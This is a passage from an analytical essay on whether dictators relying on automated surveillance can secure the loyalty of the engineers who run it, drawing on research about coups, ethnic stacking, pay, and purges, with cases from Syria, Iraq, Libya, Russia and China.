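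A ruler who replaced a mixed team of engineers with his own people would face a similar problem, and the handover would be harder. A new colonel can take over a regiment fairly quickly, but a new administrator usually has to learn the system from the person he is replacing. That person keeps his access while he teaches, and he can guess that he is being replaced. He has no troops to stage a coup, but he could obstruct the handover.

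Harkness's result also suggests that a ruler could avoid the extra coup attempts by stacking a new organization with his own people from the start. Those attempts came where the officer corps was already diverse, and a new organization has nobody to displace. Many automated enforcement units are new, so their founders have a better opportunity to do this than rulers who took over existing armies had.

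### The people left out

Even if nobody resists the stacking, the groups a ruler shuts out can still rebel. In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) combined a dataset on which ethnic groups hold power in sub-Saharan Africa with his own data on the ethnicity of people who plotted coups and rebellions there. He found that ethnic exclusion lowers the risk of a coup but raises the risk of civil war. People without posts in the government or army are badly placed to stage a coup, so if they want to remove the ruler they have to fight him from outside.

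Rulers were especially likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power. In the first three years after such a purge, these former allies and their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they were at the top of the regime. The baseline is low, because people at the top of a regime rarely need to rebel. Rulers probably also purge allies they have already fallen out with, so the purge may not have caused every rebellion that followed.

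Roessler later called this dilemma the coup–civil war trap. According to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's summary of his 2016 book, members of a ruling coalition build personal networks inside the security forces because none of them can trust the others not to seize power. Some rulers share power despite that danger. A review of the book, *Philip Roessler. Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, reports that power-sharing is more common where the government and its challengers are both strong. Rebellions are then less likely, but coups are more likely.

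Automated enforcement might make exclusion more tempting. If cameras and intercepted calls help a ruler find rebels early, he risks less by angering a group he keeps out of government. Excluded engineers are unlikely to start a civil war, but they can emigrate or help rebels, and they take their knowledge of the system with them.

### Syria's Alawite officers

After half a century of stacking in Syria, Alawites held all of the top 40 posts in the armed forces by 2020, and those officers came from a narrow part of the country, according to a study for the Omran Center for Strategic Studies that its author summarized for the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Alawites make up about 10 percent of Syrians according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), or 10 to 13 percent according to RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore. They have had close links to the state since 1963, when a committee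 of officers including Hafez al-Asad carried out a coup.

Syria's Alawites were too few to fill the whole army. The Middle East Institute links their declining share of the army and the intelligence services to a falling birth rate. When the civil war began, most soldiers were Sunnis, although Alawites still held far more than their share of senior posts. During the war, Alawites became the majority at every level.

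As the theory predicts, the vast majority of senior officers were still loyal to Hafez's son Bashar more than two years into the uprising. The Doha Institute's *Why Most Syrian Officers Remain Loyal to Assad* called this entirely predictable. Other things besides sect also held the officers together. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assad's Officer Ghetto* (2015) treats the military housing system in Damascus as crucial to their cohesion. The officers often shared a sect, a neighborhood and an enemy, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to their loyalty.

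But loyal officers did not make the army effective. According to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, officers from Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah coordinated Syrian units, especially between 2014 and 2017, and Russia supplied air support. Syria's intelligence services forced soldiers to fight and handed out some of the money they extracted from the country. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* describes how the army's command and structure decayed over years, although the army greatly outnumbered the opposition on paper.

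Rebels captured Aleppo in late November 2024 and Damascus on 8 December, and Asad fled to Russia. One observer quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) thought Asad had enough loyal troops to defend the capital for at least a while, and that somebody had decided not to defend it. Loyalist units apparently did not fight for the Alawite coast either, where shared fate should have mattered most. Analysts also blame the regime's collapse on falling living standards and the transfer of tens of thousands of officers and soldiers to the reserves.

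Syria in Transition reports that several dozen of the most senior officers began preparing their escape soon after Aleppo fell. Officers of the second and third rank could keep their jobs and stay safe by changing sides overnight. The rebels forbade mass sackings and reprisals against the bureaucracy, and let Asad's prime minister stay in office. A shared fate keeps a group loyal only if its members believe the enemy will punish them all, and the rebels had given them reason to doubt that.

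Alawites had reason to worry. A United Nations inquiry later reported that about 1,400 people, mostly civilians, died in massacres in March 2025, mainly in Alawite areas. But in December 2024, many officers evidently thought surrender was safer than fighting for Asad.

Syria therefore fits Roessler's trade-off fairly well. No coup succeeded after 1970, but the regime fought a long civil war and finally lost it. The collapse also supports Paine's warning that guards may stand aside, even though stacking is supposed to prevent this.

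### The trade-off between loyalty and competence

Gunitsky quotes Hannah Arendt's claim that dictators replaced talented people with "crackpots and fools" because their mediocrity was the best guarantee of loyalty. It is not obvious why mediocrity would guarantee loyalty, since fools can also be disloyal.

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offered an explanation in their 2011 article *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In their model, an enemy of the ruler may invite the vizier, the ruler's chief minister, to join a plot. The vizier does not know for certain how strong the enemy is, but a competent vizier can judge this better than an incompetent one. That ability would help him protect the ruler, but it also helps him recognize when he is likely to gain from betrayal.

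In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all plots are strong and half are weak. If the vizier joins, a strong plot succeeds 80 percent of the time and a weak one 20 percent. Joining a successful plot is worth 1 to him, joining a failed one is worth 0, and staying loyal is worth 0.6.

A vizier who cannot tell strong plots from weak ones expects 0.5 from joining, so he always stays loyal. One who can always tell them apart expects 0.8 from a strong plot, so he joins it. Now let q be the probability that a vizier judges a plot correctly. When he believes that a plot is strong, joining is worth

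0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

This exceeds 0.6 when q is greater than 2/3. The ruler is safe with a vizier who is right 60 percent of the time, but one who is right 90 percent of the time will betray him whenever a plot looks strong. To keep the best judge loyal, he would have to make the post worth more than 0.8. Egorov and Sonin point out that promises of reward have limited value, because a ruler can keep them only if he survives. They expect weak rulers to be the most likely to settle for mediocre ministers.

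In a later paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression makes the problem worse. It protects the ruler for now but gives him more to lose if he falls from power, so he puts loyalty further ahead of competence and makes worse decisions. Gehlbach and two colleagues are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to become the ruler and the ruler may decide to hire nobody, which is similar to what a dictator attempts when he hopes to replace his ministers with automation.

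*Dictators and Their Viziers* uses "competence" to mean political judgment, which is different from technical skill. A brilliant programmer may have no idea whether a colonel's plot will succeed. But an operator who can read intercepted calls may know who has joined it, even if he isn't especially clever. A ruler can make himself safer by appointing a dull defense minister, but a dull administrator may know almost as much about the ruler's enemies as a brilliant one with the same access.

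Technical skill matters more in Alexei Zakharov's model in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016). In this model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival, and also does another job, such as running economic policy. The better he is at that job, the more likely a successor is to hire him if the ruler falls. Competent people therefore have less to lose from a change of ruler.

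Suppose, for illustration, that a post is worth 100 to its holder and that extra effort on the ruler's behalf raises the ruler's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. A subordinate with a 20 percent chance of keeping an equally good post under the next ruler gains 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8 from the effort. One with an 80 percent chance gains only 0.1 × (100 − 80) = 2. The less employable subordinate will therefore accept four times as much trouble or danger for the ruler.

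In Alexei Zakharov's model, rulers who care more about performance hire more competent people and fall sooner. Rulers who care more about the future choose incompetent subordinates more often. Zakharov concludes that we should not expect long-lived dictatorships to have better economic records than others, and says this matches what we observe.

AI operators are close to the worst case for the ruler, because their skills would be useful to almost any successor and often to employers abroad. Ethnic stacking partly offsets this if a successor would refuse to hire people from the old ruler's group. The ruler would ideally hire a talented engineer whom nobody else would employ. But his enemies can improve that engineer's prospects by promising to keep him on, as the Syrian rebels did with Asad's officials.

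### Scientists whom dictators could not replace

Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both depended on technical staff for their nuclear programs. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes the programs from the point of view of the scientists and managers as well as the rulers. Neither ruler understood nuclear science, and their scientists told them only part of what was happening.

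Libya's scientists often did not come to work. According to Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), also by Braut-Hegghammer, some disliked the commute and others had taken second jobs because their pay was so low. The regime could not simply dismiss them, partly because Libya had too few scientists and had to hire foreigners, including many Egyptians. When Egypt and Libya came into conflict in 1977, some of the Egyptians went on strike and apparently won better conditions. Libyan scientists spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges and produced nothing. Staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it.

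Iraq had more capable scientists, but its managers alternated between promoting people for merit and for connections. In 1985 the leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. Saddam knew he was not getting the full story, but his state was too weak to audit the program.

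When the scientists could no longer hide the delays, they blamed another agency. Saddam responded by giving the whole bomb project to that agency's head, Hussein Kamil, who was married to Saddam's daughter. Putting a relative in charge fits the strategy of ethnic stacking and reliance on kin, but the results were mixed. Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. The program began to make progress, partly because he broke Saddam's rule against seeking help from abroad. In the fall of 1990 he falsely told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of having nuclear weapons. Five years later he fled to Jordan and told UN inspectors about Iraq's weapons programs.

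Braut-Hegghammer nevertheless thinks Iraq would most likely have had the bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Saddam's personal rule slowed the work and hid its failures, but it did not make success impossible.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans examined 17 national projects to build nuclear weapons. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. If the technology had simply become easier, one would expect the later projects to have done better. Hymans argues that efficient projects need managers who respect scientists' professionalism, and that states with weak institutions let rulers interfere and destroy that professionalism.

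Three successes are too few for a precise average. They took 5, 18 and 29 years, and only Pakistan's 18 is close to the average. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a discussion of the book by McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other explanations, and Gaurav Kampani doubted that meddling leaders had caused the failures. Braut-Hegghammer's findings also complicate the argument, since neither Saddam nor Gaddafi supervised his scientists closely. In Iraq and Libya, rulers seem to have done more harm by weakening the institutions needed to run and check complicated work than by constantly interfering.

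The comparison with AI operators is imperfect, because a ruler can go decades without an atomic bomb but may need his surveillance system next week. He would also notice some of the system's failures sooner, since it produces results every day. Still, Saddam had a feared relative running his nuclear program and could not find out whether it was working. A ruler who put his cousin in charge of a camera network would probably have the same difficulty unless the cousin understood the network himself.

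### How many candidates a small group has

In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, 2,000 can build or run advanced surveillance systems, and the ruler's ethnic group makes up 10 percent of the population. If members of the group are as likely as anyone else to have the skill, the ruler has about 200 candidates from his own group.

If running the systems takes 150 people and the ruler's group has only 200 candidates, he must hire three out of four, so he can hardly reject the lazy ones or those he distrusts. If half of the 200 live abroad or refuse to work for the security services, he has only 100 and cannot fill all the posts.

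Staffing from the ruler's own group is harder when the specialty is rare. If the group makes up 10 percent of the population and only five people in the country understand some essential component, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Relying on relatives is harder still. With one specialist per 10,000 people, an extended family of 1,000 would contain an average of 0.1 specialists, so a ruler who needed ten would almost certainly not find them in his family.

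A ruler does not need to fill every post with members of his own group. Syria's rulers concentrated on senior commands, and 200 candidates would be plenty for 20 posts with the power to change the whole system. But it is hard to know which posts those are, because the most powerful administrators may be junior. A ruler who fills the senior posts with relatives could still leave strangers with the access needed to change the system.

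Skills are also spread unevenly across groups. South Africa's white minority made up less than a fifth of the population but had far better access to education. Its government built a nuclear weapon in five years, the fastest success after 1970 in Hymans's data. If members of the group in the example were three times as likely to have the skill as people in the country as a whole, the ruler would have 600 candidates instead of 200.

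### Widening the pool

A ruler could create such an advantage deliberately by sending young people from his group to study engineering. But a degree and a few years of practice might take eight years, and Libya failed to educate enough scientists even with oil money. Gunitsky notes that a regime cannot know in advance which engineers it will need, so it would have to train many more than it used. It would also lose some of them, as Yugoslavia's nuclear program lost people to the West, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2013) review of Hymans's book. By Alexei Zakharov's logic, training also makes the problem worse because each new skill improves a loyal young man's prospects under somebody else.

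Recruiting from the party gives the ruler a larger pool, since talented people from any group can join. But people also join to advance their careers, so membership is a weaker sign of loyalty than kinship. Party members are also less tied to the ruler's fate, because they can leave the party or claim they never believed in it. Parties whose members fought a revolution together may be an exception, given what Meng and Paine found about rebel regimes, but an engineer who joins decades later did not share that experience.

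China's bomb program suggests a compromise in which a trusted party man manages experts whom the leadership has less reason to trust. Mao gave the program high priority, and Nie Rongzhen, a veteran commander of the revolution, ran it. Hymans credits Nie with giving the scientists enough freedom to do good work, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The arrangement suited a bomb because the scientists had no means of turning it on Mao. It would be riskier with an AI system that watches a ruler's own officials, because the experts would need access to it every day. Gunitsky points out that even in China, private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu, rather than party or state agencies, build the most advanced AI models.

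Foreign contractors are another way around a small pool, but they bring the dependence on other governments described above.

AI tools may help a ruler most. If they let ordinary programmers do work that used to require specialists, the number of qualified people in the example might rise from 2,000 to 20,000, including about 2,000 from the ruler's group. He could then choose carefully and replace anyone he distrusted. His operators might also become more loyal, since a successor would have less need to rehire people with common skills.

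However, the same tools could weaken the case for hiring mediocre people. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a mediocre subordinate is safe because he cannot tell which plots will succeed. In the example above, he becomes dangerous once he judges this correctly more than two-thirds of the time. An AI that helps him analyze intercepted calls for the ruler might also help him judge plots that accurately.

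## Can a ruler buy the loyalty of specialists?

A ruler who cannot find enough capable relatives can pay strangers to be loyal. Rulers have long done this with soldiers. Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's first president, subsidized his army's beer. Research on whether such spending works is moderately encouraging for rulers, but pay protects them less against engineers, who are harder to catch and easier for others to hire.

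### Do well-funded armies stage fewer coups?

In *Coups and Conflict*, Powell (2012) analyzed yearly data on 151 states from 1962 to 2008. He first estimated the chance of a coup attempt, then the chance that an attempt would succeed. In his model, a state that spends less per soldier than 80 percent of the others has a 3.3 percent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, compared with 1.9 percent for a state that spends more per soldier than 80 percent of the others.

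Attempts were also more likely to fail where spending per soldier was high, even though a well-funded army should be better at overthrowing governments. Powell suggests that soldiers who are content with their share have a reason to resist a plot by their colleagues. In a related article based on data for 1961 to 2000, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, he again found that generous funding deters coups.

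Spending per soldier covers training and weapons as well as pay. Powell used it because nobody keeps reliable records of pay cuts that did not lead to a coup. He found that armies with more tanks and armored vehicles per soldier attempted fewer coups, so equipment may also earn some goodwill. Engineers might similarly value powerful computers and interesting problems, but no coup data can confirm that.

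According to Econlib (2016), a 2014 paper by the economist Gabriel Leon covered 153 countries from 1963 to 1999 and found that coups were more likely when the military's share of national income was low compared with the country's own past average. An increase of one standard deviation in that share cut the risk of a coup over the following years from 18 to 8 percent. Leon thinks armies often stage coups to get more money.

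Officers who seize power often do get more money for the military. *Coups d'état and defense spending* (Bove and Nisticò, 2014) compared 40 countries that had coups with artificial comparison countries, each built to resemble one of them before its coup. It found that successful coups led to a large increase in military spending as a share of the economy. A ruler who tries to buy his officers' loyalty therefore has to compete with what they could give themselves after a coup.

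Who receives the money also matters. In the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl found that devoting a larger share of spending to defense helped prevent coups by senior officers. For lower-ranking combat officers, higher social spending reduced the risk, but defense spending did not. A bigger budget for the surveillance ministry might similarly please its director but not the junior administrator who controls access to the system.

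### How fear of coups distorts the figures

A government that fears a coup may change what it spends, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a president hears of a plot and raises his officers' pay, but they overthrow him anyway. The statistics will show high spending just before a coup, even if the raise made the coup less likely.

In *Grand Extortion*, Collier and Hoeffler (2006) compare such raises to protection money. In their model, officers can threaten to make a coup more likely unless the government increases the military budget. Because the threat could get them purged, they make it only where the danger of a coup is already high enough to extract a large payment. Where the danger is lower, a government that becomes slightly more worried about coups should spend less on its army, because every extra officer is another potential plotter.

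The data broadly fit the model. When the estimated risk of a coup was below about 9 percent a year, governments facing more risk spent less on their armed forces, but above that level they spent more. To separate the effect of spending on coup risk from governments' reaction to that risk, Collier and Hoeffler used factors that influence military budgets but should not directly cause coups, such as neighboring countries' spending. In their global sample, spending had no significant effect on coup risk. In Africa, where the risk was almost double the global level, higher spending reduced the risk of a successful coup but had a weaker effect on plots and failed attempts.

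These results partly contradict Powell's. He found that national income had no clear effect on coup attempts once he accounted for spending per soldier. Collier and Hoeffler found that income mattered and that, outside Africa, military spending did not. Rich countries tend to spend more on each soldier, so it is hard to tell which of the two deters coups. Collier and Hoeffler also measured military spending as a share of national income rather than per soldier, and their global data left out failed coups.

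Fear of a coup can distort the comparison in either direction. If frightened governments cut their armies, low spending comes before coups and money looks more useful than it is, whereas if they spend more, money looks less useful. More recently, Goel and Nelson found in *Does Military Spending Stabilize or Destabilize Governments?* that higher military spending went with more fragile governments in over 150 countries between 2006 and 2023. This finding has the same problem, because fragile governments have more reason to spend. Fragility also covers much more than coups.

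Money probably helps where coups are a serious danger, and letting an army's budget fall well below its usual level looks risky. But the research does not show how much loyalty a given sum will buy, even from soldiers.

### Why promises of pay are hard to believe

A ruler who pays people because he fears them has a reason to stop paying them once the danger has passed. They can foresee this, so they may not believe his promises. Economists call this a commitment problem.

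*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a rich elite that builds a strong army to prevent democracy, but the army can then stage a coup. The elite can pay the soldiers an efficiency wage, which here means enough to make keeping their jobs more attractive than seizing power, or it can save the money and accept the risk of a coup.

A new democratic government inherits the old regime's army and will shrink it as soon as it can. Soldiers expect this, so although the government can raise their pay today, it cannot convince them that they will still be well paid after the cuts. If today's raise is worth less to them than a military dictatorship, they have a reason to attempt a coup while they are still strong. A foreign threat makes the government's promises more believable, because a country that needs its army for defense must keep paying it.

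The argument concerns new democracies, but it seems to apply even more strongly to a dictator's engineers. The dictator may have chosen automation so that he could depend on fewer people, and his engineers can see how quickly AI is becoming able to do their work.

Suppose an engineer will stay loyal in return for a total of 100 over the next ten years. If he trusts the ruler to keep him for all ten years, 10 a year is enough. If he expects AI to replace him after two years, he needs 50 a year. But replacing him would then save the ruler five times as much each year, which gives the engineer even less reason to trust the ruler. The ruler could make his promise to keep the engineer more believable by leaving some essential work to humans, but he would then give up part of what he wanted from automation.

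### What loyalty costs

A simple condition shows how the price of loyalty depends on the chance that a plot will succeed. Let W be the value to an AI operator of staying loyal, including his pay, and p the chance that a plot succeeds if he joins it. Let G be what he gains if it succeeds and F the value to him of failure, which is negative because he may go to prison or die. He stays loyal if

W ≥ pG + (1 − p)F.

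Suppose a successful plot is worth G = 100 to the operator and a failed one is worth F = −50. If the plot has a 40 percent chance of success, joining is worth 40 − 30 = 10, so the ruler can keep the operator loyal by making his position worth at least 10. At 60 percent, joining is worth 60 − 20 = 40, so the position must be worth four times as much. At 90 percent, it must be worth 85. If the chance is below one in three, joining has a negative value, so the operator would stay loyal even if his position were worth nothing to him.

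Pay therefore works best when plots already look unlikely to succeed. A ruler who seems about to fall may be unable to afford loyalty that a secure ruler could buy cheaply. Officers' accounts support this emphasis on who is likely to win. In a review of Singh's research on coups, War on the Rocks reports that most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They said they joined the side more likely to win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. They were describing their own past conduct, so they may have made it sound more reasonable than it was.

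A ruler can also try to lower p, for example by dividing control of the systems so that no team can carry out a plot alone.

The condition is too kind to the ruler if most of the pay lies in the future, because he can pay it only if he survives. Suppose he promises V, and an operator who stays loyal to a ruler who falls gets nothing. Suppose also that one operator's choice hardly changes the plot's chances. He then stays loyal if

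(1 − p)V ≥ pG + (1 − p)F.

With the same values for G and F, the ruler has to promise about 17 if the plot has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and 100 if it has a 60 percent chance. Paying in advance doesn't solve this problem, because an operator can usually keep money he already has whichever side he joins.

Obstruction is harder to prevent with money than joining a plot. An operator who secretly works slowly goes on collecting his salary, so a raise makes him richer without making him more helpful. Pay deters him only if he might lose it. Let q be the chance that the ruler catches him and stops his pay, and g what obstruction is worth to him, perhaps because he hates the regime. If the only penalty is losing W, he works honestly when

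qW ≥ g.

If g is 5 and the ruler catches half of all obstruction, a position worth 10 is enough to deter it. If he catches only one case in twenty, the position has to be worth 100. Because obstruction is hard to prove, the rate at which rulers would catch it may be closer to one in twenty than to half.

A ruler who depends on AI operators has one advantage over rulers who relied on whole armies, because he has far fewer people to pay, although he has to know which ones. Giving 150 operators an extra $200,000 a year would cost $30 million, while the same raise for 150,000 soldiers would cost $30 billion.

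### Russia's benefits for IT workers

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many of its IT workers began to leave. Gunitsky describes how the government tried to keep the entire pool with inducements rather than threats. It let IT workers defer conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. When Vladimir Putin ordered a mobilization seven months after the invasion, the government gave them waivers.

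The benefits were meant to keep engineers working in Russia, and loyalty was a secondary aim. Western technology companies were leaving, and the government wanted Russian firms to replace their products quickly, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Why Russia's IT sector losing tax benefits*. Most recipients had nothing to do with surveillance or policing.

The state later became less generous. *Slaughtering a sacred cow*, by Kolyandr and Prokopenko, describes a finance ministry proposal to raise IT companies' social insurance contributions from 7.6 to 15 percent, still half the rate in other sectors. Finance minister Anton Siluanov said the discount "has fulfilled its purpose". IT salaries were already 2.5 to 3 times the national average. The ministry expected to collect about 400 billion rubles ($4.9 billion) over three years. By June 2026 the 15 percent rate applied to pay below a threshold,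 according to Business Magazine's *Government expands tax benefits access for state-owned IT companies* (2026). The government also planned to abolish a tax break on sales of Russian software but postponed this after companies objected, according to VATupdate.

The mortgage subsidy may end too. CNews' *Минцифры* (2026) reports that 100,000 people had used it by July 2026. In October the government was planning to end it by the end of the year, four years early, while the digital ministry looked for a way out, according to CNews' *Власти хотят отобрать у россиян льготную ИТ-ипотеку. Минцифры ищет пути выхода* (2026). This is a mild example of the commitment problem, because the state began to reconsider the subsidy once the rush to leave that it was meant to prevent had passed.

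Russian officials said in October that the budget for 2027 to 2029 would preserve IT companies' remaining tax breaks in full, according to РИА Новости's *Правительство сохранит налоговые льготы для ИТ-компаний* (2026). CNews' *Власти собираются ввести льготы для разработчиков ИИ* (2026) describes a plan to give developers of Russia's own large AI models further tax deductions of up to 20 billion rubles per company. If that plan and the end of the mortgage subsidy both go ahead, support will shift from ordinary programmers toward the companies whose models the state most wants. Engineers at those companies will gain only if their employers pass the money on.

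The state can also take these benefits away. Companies qualify through accreditation by the digital ministry, and employees can lose their draft deferment and cheap mortgage if their company loses that accreditation. In June 2026, nearly 3,000 companies were at risk of losing it only because they had not yet applied to renew it, according to CNews' *Власти предупреждают* (2026).

The ministry has tried to use this power for political purposes. In spring 2026 it wanted large internet companies to block customers who used virtual private networks (VPNs), which help Russians get around censorship. IntelliNews' *Russian authorities crack down on VPN use* reports that companies risked losing their accreditation if they refused. Many popular services had complied by mid-April, including the bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. But Meduza (2026) mentions a different threat, removal from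 the "white lists" of approved sites, so the companies may not have complied to keep the benefits of accreditation.

The draft deferment is probably the benefit most useful to the state. It costs the state little, and a man who loses his job may lose his deferment at once. A tax break for his employer, by contrast, may never reach him. However, the deferment will be worth less to him once the war is over, and it does not help women or men too old for the draft.

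There is little evidence of how well the whole package has worked. *Majority of Russian IT Specialists Do Not Plan to Relocate*, from HSE University in Moscow, reports that most of the country's IT specialists intend to stay. That does not show that the benefits persuaded them, since the people keenest to leave had probably already gone. Engineers may also stay for reasons unrelated to loyalty to Putin, such as liking where they live.

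### What money cannot buy

An operator with a foreign job offer compares his position with that offer as well as with joining a plot. If the offer is worth 30 to him, the ruler in the earlier example has to pay at least 30 to keep him, even if the plot is so unlikely to succeed that 10 would have kept him loyal. Russia's draft deferment removes one reason to leave, but it only partly helps, because an engineer who emigrates usually escapes the draft too, and one who wants a freer life still has reason to go.

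A ruler will find it harder to know how much pay would overcome a moral objection. High pay may attract people who have no objection to surveillance, and it may persuade others not to ask what their work is for. But an engineer who accepted a job matching faces to passports may object when the police use his system to find wounded protesters. That would happen during a mass protest, when the ruler has little time to negotiate. The Ghanaian officers' answers suggest that self-interest often outweighs political belief, but those men were choosing sides in a coup that had already begun. Most of them also had soldiers to protect, while an engineer who quietly stops cooperating may put only himself at risk.

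The most dangerous competitor for an operator's loyalty is someone in the ruler's circle. An interior minister or a ruler's brother may already command armed men, which raises p. He can also promise the operators the same jobs on better terms, which raises G. In the example with a 60 percent chance of success, raising G from 100 to 150 increases the price of loyalty from 40 to 70. The ruler has to pay this every year, but his rival pays only if he wins, and can then use the state's money.

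Oil wealth does not necessarily help a ruler outbid a rival for the operators' loyalty. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that natural resources give an elite more money to buy off its army, but also give the army more to seize. Likewise, a rival can offer operators more by promising them a share of the oil revenue.

But the rival also has a commitment problem, because he will know the operators were willing to sell out their last employer.

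## Can a ruler purge, rotate or watch people he cannot easily replace?

A ruler who doubts an operator's loyalty can get rid of him, move him to another post before he becomes dangerous, or keep him and watch him closely. Rulers have long done all three to their officers. An engineer is easier to disarm than an officer, because the ruler only has to cancel his access, but the engineer may be the only person who knows how part of the system works.

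### Why purges can provoke coups

A purge removes a threat, but it also warns everyone who expects to be next. In 1971 Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his successor. Within 17 hours they had taken over the main state buildings and arrested Sharif and the new chief.

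Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, uses these cases to ask how other rulers get away with it. One theory is that they purge in secret, but other insiders can usually see a purge happening, and Saddam Hussein even announced the names of suspected officers in front of their colleagues. Sudduth's answer is timing. Let p₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed now, and p₂ the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left his officers alone. A purge of severity c lowers the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). It doesn't lower the present chance, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. The officers put up with the purge if

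p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁.

Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding now and a 50 percent chance later. The ruler can purge until the later chance also falls to 20 percent, and his officers will still lose nothing by waiting. If the chances are reversed, the officers have a reason to strike now even if he purges nobody. Rulers should therefore purge when they are temporarily safe, although they need to purge most when in danger.

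Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found purges in the armed forces or security services in 320 of 3,200 leader-years. The count includes dismissals and demotions, though some scholars think a purge has to end in jail or death, according to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*.

A leader who has just taken power in a coup should be unusually safe, because everyone has seen that enough soldiers support him. Sudduth's estimates imply that in the first year, such a leader's odds of being removed by another coup were about a third of those of a leader who came to power in some other way, and his odds of purging his officers were about three times as high. Both differences faded within a few years.

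The pattern also held for leaders in general. When the risk of a successful coup fell one percentage point below the country's usual level, the odds of a purge rose by roughly 8 to 11 percent. That risk is estimated from things like national income and the military budget, so the figure is approximate. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the common view, which Roessler shares, that rulers purge because the danger of a coup is high.

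### Do purges keep rulers in power?

A failed coup also shows that the ruler has more support than the plotters hoped, and in Sudduth's data leaders who had survived one had about twice the odds of carrying out a purge. *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) found that authoritarian leaders who purged more severely after a failed coup stayed in power longer, while democratic leaders gained nothing from purging. Changing the military budget did not help leaders last longer either, which is a further reason to doubt that a ruler who fears a coup can buy safety.

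After the failed coup of 2016 in Turkey, the purge also reached the state's technical agencies. *The Urge to Purge* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) forecast from its data that President Recep Tayyip Erdogan was likely to stay in power until 2026.

It is hard to tell how much of this survival the purges caused. If rulers purge when they are already strong, as Sudduth argues, then rulers who purge harshly would tend to last longer even if purging didn't help them. The size of the benefit is uncertain too. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth, 2026), a later article on China, reports that a military purge within the past three years makes a successful attempt to remove the leader nearly 13 percent less likely. But in the 2016 paper, purges had no statistically clear effect on the risk of a successful coup.

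### Whom rulers purge

Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, followed 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, including the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta, between 1922 and 2020. Rulers purged 32 percent of the members who were there when the regime began, but only 11 percent of those who joined later. Differences in age, length of service and military background did not explain the gap.

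Founding members are more dangerous to a ruler than those who joined later, because they negotiated their posts when he still needed their help, filled their departments with people who owed them their jobs, and had already conspired with one another. Later members took over departments that somebody else had built, and usually owed their promotion to the ruler.

Rulers were also more likely to jail the founders they purged and to execute the later members. They jailed 23 of the 46 purged founders and executed 2, while they jailed 8 of the 45 purged later members and executed 20. Goldring and Matthews think prison is a compromise between leaving a rival free and executing him. Angola's president expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, in the 1970s but left him free, and Alves organized a coup attempt in which his men killed seven senior members of the regime. Executions can frighten the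 survivors into acting first. In Equatorial Guinea, Francisco Macías had reportedly ordered the murder of ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet when his nephew, fearing he would be next, overthrew him.

The evidence on punishment covers only 91 people, so it is weaker than the evidence on who gets purged. The Soviet Union also accounts for more than a quarter of the whole sample, though the results hold without it.

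None of the 572 was there to run a computer system, but a team of engineers has founders too. The people who designed a surveillance system often hired the rest of the staff, know each other well, and understand parts of the system that nobody wrote down. A ruler would have the most reason to fear these people but would also lose the most by removing them. He might prefer to imprison them, since a jailed engineer can still answer questions. Stalin's police put the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to work in a prison design bureau after arresting him. But an aircraft designer can work on paper, whereas a prisoner maintaining a live surveillance system would need the same access that made him dangerous.

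### China's missing generals

Since 2023, China has been purging officers with rare skills. Its Rocket Force operates the country's land-based missiles, including nuclear ones. In July 2023 Xi Jinping replaced the force's commander and its political commissar with men from the navy and the air force. As outsiders, they had fewer friends in the Rocket Force who might join them in a plot, but they also had less experience with missiles than the men they replaced.

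The purge then reached the top of the armed forces, in the same years that China reorganized its cyber and space forces. By March 2026, Xi had removed five of the six generals who sat with him on the Central Military Commission, which commands the military, according to Sudduth. The most senior was Zhang Youxia, previously regarded as a close ally, whose investigation the defense ministry announced in January. Li (2026), in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that Xi had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. The party expelled another 33 people on 29 October, according to Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*.

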